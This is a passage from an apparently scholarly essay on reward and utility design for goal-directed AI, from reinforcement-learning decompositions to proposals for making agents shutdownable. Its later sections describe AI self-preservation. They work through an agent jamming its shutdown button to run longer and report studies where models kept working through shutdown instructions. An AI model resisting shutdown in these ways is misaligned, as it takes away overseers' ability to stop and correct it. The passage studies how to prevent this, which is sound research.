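A good test has to separate what an agent values from what it believes. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses a simple grid world described in text, where the researchers know every state, every transition and the best action. A bad move in this world could come from a mistaken picture of the grid, a preference for the wrong destination, or a failure to use what the agent has represented. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's preferences from its internal activity, but finding utilities inside a network does not distinguish these cases, because a network can contain information without using it to choose actions.

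An experiment on longer tasks could test whether an agent divides its time by the same priorities it shows in separate choices. Suppose an agent has four blocks of time to divide between repairing software and answering customers, and it knows what each block will achieve. Successive blocks of repair work fix 4, 3, 1 and 1 faults, while successive blocks of customer work answer 10, 8, 6 and 5 messages. In separate choices, the agent treats one repaired fault as worth three messages. If the same utility function directs its work, it should give two blocks to each job, because the first two repair blocks are worth 12 and 9 messages, the first two customer blocks are worth 10 and 8, and no other block is worth more than 6.

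The researchers would then change the rate but keep the job the same. They might use unrelated questions to train the agent to value a fault and a message equally. It should then spend all four blocks on messages, and look up more about customers and less about the software. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar with a small model that only answered questions. They trained it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6% before the training.

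To distinguish one function from a set of local ones, the researchers would repeat the job with different tools, instructions and lengths, and let the agent carry unspent time from one setting to the next. They would have to say in advance which differences could reasonably change the rate at which the agent trades repairs for answered messages, since otherwise some function would fit whatever it did. A single function predicts the same rate wherever nothing relevant has changed, while local priorities allow the rate to differ. An agent whose rates differed could move time back and forth between settings and finish with fewer repairs and fewer answered messages than it could have had. If the agent's answers to direct questions changed after the training but it still gave two blocks to each job, the utilities fitted to those answers would not be directing its work.

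## What follows for the design of goal-directed AI

The designers of an AI system can decide in advance whether to score everything it does with a single number or to give each part its own goal and find a way to reconcile them. This choice comes up most often in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to act in ways that increase them.

### One reward for everything

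Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

A designer can treat a goal as a ranking of histories and of lotteries between them. A history is a record of everything an agent observes and does. If the ranking satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function $u$ represents it. The designer could then reward each step with the resulting change in $u$, and the rewards would add up to the utility of the whole history. But calculating this reward may require remembering everything that has happened so far, and designers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest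 step.

For this, the goal has to meet a fifth condition. Suppose a cleaning robot has equal chances of a good afternoon and a bad one, and a morning chore will come before only one of the two. In its simplest form, the condition requires that it make no difference which one. The chore then adds or subtracts the same amount whatever follows it. The general form also lets a step $t$ shrink the value of the history $h$ that comes after it:

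$$u(t, h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if such a reward and discount exist.

Some simple goals can't be expressed by a Markov reward. Suppose a robot should turn a different way in each of two rooms, in either order, and its reward for each turn depends only on the room and the direction. If left–right is at least as good as left–left, then turning right in the second room must earn at least as much reward as turning left there. If right–left is at least as good as right–right, then turning left there must earn at least as much as turning right. Both turns in the second room therefore earn the same reward, and by the same reasoning so do both turns in the first, so all four routes tie. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021)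 proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks, and gives efficient algorithms for checking whether a task is one of them.

A defender of the single reward can reply that the robot only needs a better memory. If its present state includes the turn it took in the first room, the reward can depend on whether the second turn is different. This is like including the context in the description of an outcome, and it has the same weakness. It also gives the robot more to keep track of and learn.

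Goals with limits cause a different difficulty. Suppose a firm wants its robot to deliver as many parcels as possible while using no more than 10 units of energy a day on average. It has three plans:

| Plan | Parcels a day | Energy a day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 12 |
| C | 2 | 8 |

The firm prefers A to B because B breaks the energy limit. But suppose a coin toss decides each day between the chosen plan and C. Mixing A with C delivers an average of 3 parcels for 9 units of energy, and mixing B with C delivers 4 for 10. Both averages are within the limit, so the firm prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. A fixed penalty per unit of energy wouldn't make A the single best plan. If the penalty is less than one parcel per unit, the robot chooses B, and if it is more, the robot chooses C. At exactly one parcel, all three plans tie.

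Bowling and colleagues conclude that such aims do not always fit their definition of a goal. This raises a useful question about what the limit is for, though the conclusion may seem too convenient. If the battery holds only 10 units, B is not an option and the problem disappears. If the firm is worried about its electricity bill, a price for energy expresses its aim better than a limit does.

### Several rewards kept apart

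*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues against using a single number for reward at all. It responds to David Silver and colleagues, who had claimed that maximising one reward is enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence. Vamplew and colleagues propose giving a system a separate reward for each objective. A self-driving car, for example, would receive separate rewards for travel time, energy use and expected harm.

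Part of the case for multiple rewards is that a weighted sum of objectives can't pick out every reasonable compromise. The hospital administrator Robert faced this problem when no fixed weighting of children against pensioners favoured the programme that saved one of each. Multiple rewards can express such compromises, but Bowling and colleagues point out that this requires giving up at least one of their axioms.

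The more practical argument for keeping goals separate is that their relative importance can change. Suppose one route takes a car 30 minutes and 5 units of energy, and another takes 40 minutes and 3 units. If a unit of energy counts as much as 2 minutes, the routes total 40 and 46, and the car should take the first. If energy later counts four times as much, they total 70 and 64, and it should take the second. A system that has kept time and energy separate can compute the new totals and switch at once, while one that has learned only the totals 40 and 46 has to learn again.

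Vamplew and colleagues also think separate rewards are safer. The people who specify a system's goals will probably get the trade-offs wrong the first time, and separate rewards let them see which trade-off led to a bad result and correct it. In their example, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system tracks its objectives separately and also tracks its uncertainty about the right trade-off, it can ask a person or shut down the line. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the system has to act first and let people review the decision afterwards.

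They admit that people may not be able to oversee a system much more intelligent than they are, because it might deceive them or reason in ways they can't follow. The design also still needs a common scale, because the car has to choose one route and needs some function that combines time, energy and harm to do so. By keeping the rewards separate, the designers postpone weighing them against each other and leave that step where somebody can inspect and change it.

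### Subtasks with their own goals

Even a well-chosen reward may be too hard to maximise directly. Camara showed that a system with many linked decisions may have no fast way to find the best combination. Designers often respond by dividing a long task into subtasks, each with its own goal. Thomas Dietterich developed one such method, MAXQ, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*.

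One of its examples is a taxi that has to fetch a passenger and deliver her. MAXQ splits the value of starting a subtask $a$ as part of a larger task $i$ in state $s$ into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

$V$ is the reward from the subtask, and $C$ is the reward from the rest of the larger task after the subtask ends. Suppose a taxi receives a reward of −1 for each action and 20 for a delivery. Fetching the passenger takes one move and a pickup, so $V$ is −2. Delivering her takes seven moves and a set-down, so $C$ is 20 − 8 = 12. The total is 10. The taxi can use the same navigation routine to fetch and to deliver, and the routine needs no information about passengers or fares.

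A robot that completes each subtask in the fewest possible moves can still take a longer route than necessary if it ignores what comes next. Suppose it has to leave a room and reach a goal next door, and its designer has made these two separate subtasks. The room has two doors. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. If the robot starts three moves from the upper door and one from the lower one, it leaves by the lower door and takes 1 + 6 = 7 moves in total. Leaving by the upper door would take 3 + 2 = 5.

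Dietterich calls a solution recursively optimal if each subtask is solved as well as possible given the solutions of the subtasks below it. A hierarchically optimal solution is the best overall solution that the division into subtasks allows. He aims for recursive optimality, the weaker standard, because it lets a system solve a subtask once and reuse the solution anywhere. For example, the quickest way out of a room stays the same wherever the goal is in the building, although a different exit may make the whole trip shorter.

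The designer can remove the detour by giving the subtask a reward of −2 for ending at the upper door and −6 for ending at the lower one. The robot then compares −3 − 2 = −5 with −1 − 6 = −7 and takes the upper door. It still needs no map of the next room, because the two rewards capture everything about that room that matters here. They play the same role as a value placed on time.

The numbers are hard to find. One method guesses them, solves all the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It eventually finds the best solution the hierarchy allows, but it may take as long as solving the undivided problem. In practice, Dietterich gave every successful ending a reward of 0 and every other ending a large penalty, such as −100. This worked well on his test problems, although he found it easy to make mistakes. For example, if the second subtask counts as finished when the robot reaches the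 goal or leaves the second room, the robot may walk back through the nearest door and repeat this forever.

Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, offer a partial solution. The value of ending at a particular door depends on everything that happens afterwards, so storing it in full can take a lot of memory. But the system already estimates the value of different actions for the larger tasks. Marthi and colleagues calculate the exit values from those estimates, and show that in many cases a system can then avoid both the detours and the storage problem.

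### Modules that share control

Some goals are active at the same time, unlike subtasks, which take turns. A person walking down a busy street has to follow the pavement while avoiding other people and looking for a shop. *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior* explains that a single learner struggles with such scenes because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of things it has to track. If ten objects can each be in ten places, a single learner has to handle ten billion possible arrangements, while ten modules that each track one object have only a hundred states in total.

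Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give each module its own reward and its own learning process. Each module estimates how much of its reward will follow if the agent takes each available action now. A central arbitrator adds up the estimates for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum. It can therefore choose a compromise that would be missed if each module submitted only its highest-scoring action. For example, if two modules score one action 10 and 0, a second 0 and 10, and a third 8 and 8, neither module scores the third action highest, but it has the highest sum.

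The sums are reliable only if the modules make their estimates in the right way. Suppose a household robot has one module for tidying and one for charging. If the robot stays where it is, it earns 3 for each module, or 6 in total. If it goes out to the corridor, it can then go either to the kitchen, which earns 5 for tidying and nothing for charging, or to the charger, which earns 5 for charging and nothing for tidying. The corridor is therefore worth 5 in total, so the robot should stay.

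Q-learning, a common method, values each action as if the agent will take the action with the highest value for that learner at every later step. If each module learns this way, the tidying module's value for the corridor is based on the robot turning into the kitchen, and the charging module's is based on it going to the charger. Both values are 5, though the robot can't go to both places. Sarsa, another common method, instead values an action using the one the agent actually takes next.

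| What the modules report | Tidying | Charging | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Corridor, with Q-learning | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Corridor, with Sarsa, if the robot then turns into the kitchen | 5 | 0 | 5 |

With Q-learning the robot goes to the corridor and ends up with 5 instead of 6. The two learning rules differ in a single term. If module $j$ receives reward $r_j$ and the agent arrives in state $s'$, the module moves its estimate towards one of these values:

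$$\text{Q-learning: } r_j + \gamma \max_{a} Q_j(s',a) \qquad\quad \text{Sarsa: } r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s',a')$$

where $a'$ is the action the whole agent takes next. Expected rewards add up as long as they all describe the same future. With Sarsa they do, so the sum of the modules' estimates behaves like the estimate of a single learner that receives the total reward. Russell and Zimdars show that the agent then reaches the best overall policy. With Q-learning each module describes a future in which it alone is in control, and the sum describes no possible future at all.

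Each module in this design has its own rewards, but it can't always predict them if it ignores most of the world. If the robot goes to the kitchen only when the kitchen is dirty, for example, the charging module needs some information about the kitchen to predict its rewards accurately. The rewards must also be in the same unit, and the designer's real objective must be their sum. If a full battery is valuable only because it allows more tidying, rewarding the two separately could make the robot keep charging long after it has enough power for the work.

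### Safety before everything else

Adding up rewards lets any goal outweigh any other if enough is at stake. Designers who want to rule this out for safety can put the goals in a strict order, so that a lower goal matters only when options tie on every higher one. Vamplew and colleagues mention that a single number can't represent this kind of ordering. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe systems need utilities of a similar kind, in which some things outweigh any amount of others. The paper applies its theory to a machine that receives both a shutdown instruction and a person's preferences about its work, and that could block the instruction or cause its own shutdown.

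An agent that gives avoiding injury a large weight can still accept small risks of injury for small gains. Suppose a delivery robot treats one injury as equal to 1,000 undelivered parcels and can deliver at most 50 a day. It would never accept a certain injury for a day's deliveries, but it would accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of injury for an expected gain of more than a tenth of a parcel. A strict order that puts avoiding injury first forbids that trade for any number of parcels.

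It also makes the robot nearly useless, because staying in the depot is always slightly safer than making a trip. Defenders of strict orders can treat all risks below a threshold as equal, so that the robot delivers parcels whenever the risk is low enough. But small risks add up over many trips, as they did over the meals of Simon's organism. To set the threshold well, the designers therefore need to know how often the robot will go out and how much they value its deliveries.

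### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes keeping AI systems from resisting shutdown by removing a comparison from their preferences instead of ranking one thing above another. The paper starts from two theorems about agents with complete preferences. For such agents, exact indifference about when they are shut down is too fragile to rely on. If an agent wants paperclips and is exactly indifferent between running for one day and running for two, a slight improvement to the longer run makes the agent prefer it and possibly resist shutdown, while a slight improvement to the shorter run may lead the agent to try to get itself shut down.

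Thornley suggests training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters before it is shut down. Such an agent prefers making 20 paperclips in two days to making 19 in two days, but has no preference between any one-day trajectory and any two-day trajectory, however much better one of them becomes. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. His rule about options already turned down protects such an agent from money pumps.

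In the real world, almost any action leaves some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one. Thornley proves that, under further conditions, the agent then chooses option $X$ over option $Y$ if

$$\sum_l u(X \mid l) > \sum_l u(Y \mid l)$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the agent runs for length $l$. The probabilities of the different lengths do not appear.

Suppose an agent running a paperclip factory has an even chance of running for one day or two, and makes 10 paperclips a day. It could use one paperclip's worth of wire to jam the shutdown button, which would raise the chance of a second day to 90%. An ordinary maximiser compares an average of 15 paperclips with 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 19 = 18, and jams the button. Thornley's agent adds the totals for the two possible lengths without weighting them by probability. It compares 10 + 20 = 30 with 9 + 19 = 28,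 and leaves the button alone. The agent's goal is as bad as before, but it has no reason to protect itself. Thornley considers this the main advantage of his proposal, because it may be much easier to train an agent to lack one kind of preference than to train it to want what people want.

The formula also brings back some of the comparisons that the gaps removed, because the agent needs a common scale to add utilities for one day and two days. If shutdown after one day is very rare, the designers would want results after one day to count for less. They can give those results less weight when they fix the relative scales, as long as the agent does not adjust the scales when its own actions change the odds of shutdown.

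### Testing the idea

Thornley and several co-authors first tried out a training method on simple agents in a small grid, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and a language model. The agents collected coins in grids where pressing a button delayed shutdown. For a coin worth $c$ in the $i$-th round, an agent received

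$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

where $a$ is how often it had already chosen a run of the same length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length. With $\lambda$ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run in the first two rounds would get 0.9 for a perfect long run in the third and 1.11 for a perfect short one. Variety therefore pays. But the agent can't remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

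Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected, given the length of its run. They measured neutrality by how evenly the agent divided its choices between lengths; an even split between two lengths scored 1. On 200 grids not seen in training, two versions of the neural network scored 0.74 and 0.75 for usefulness and 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, about what a 79–21 split would score. The networks were 11% and 18% more useful than networks with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorising the training grids. The language model, which only had to pick from lists of possible actions, scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

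A later account of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a harder test, in which language models could give something up to influence when they would be shut down. Training reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 in a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in a Llama model. That is a large improvement, but an agent of the kind Thornley describes would never make that trade.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects to this safety because it brings a large loss that the measure of usefulness does not capture. In one of the grids, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press the button and collect one worth 4 in a long run. An agent that presses the button half the time averages 3, while one that always presses it gets 4. If the second coin is worth 400, the averages are 201 and 400. Yet both agents score 1 for usefulness,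 because each collects all it can in the time it has. The loss has no upper limit, since the second coin could be worth any amount.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the number of coins would be closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. They use their own measure because an agent that always chose the longer run would have the preference they want to remove. The even split also comes from a toy world where the agent directly chooses how long it runs. When every option leaves the length uncertain, Thornley's agent follows the formula instead of choosing at random. It still gives up any benefit that comes only from running longer.

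Thorstad also doubts that designers need to make this sacrifice. An agent that cares about people should treat an urgent request to shut down as evidence that carrying on would do harm. He cites a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which three of thirteen models kept working through a shutdown 88 to 95% of the time. When the researchers told these models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Another team found that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models. These results suggest that much of the resistance came from confusion about the task, but the models were solving mathematical problems and little was at stake. Thornley designed his proposal for agents that do not care what people want, and a clearer request would not affect them.
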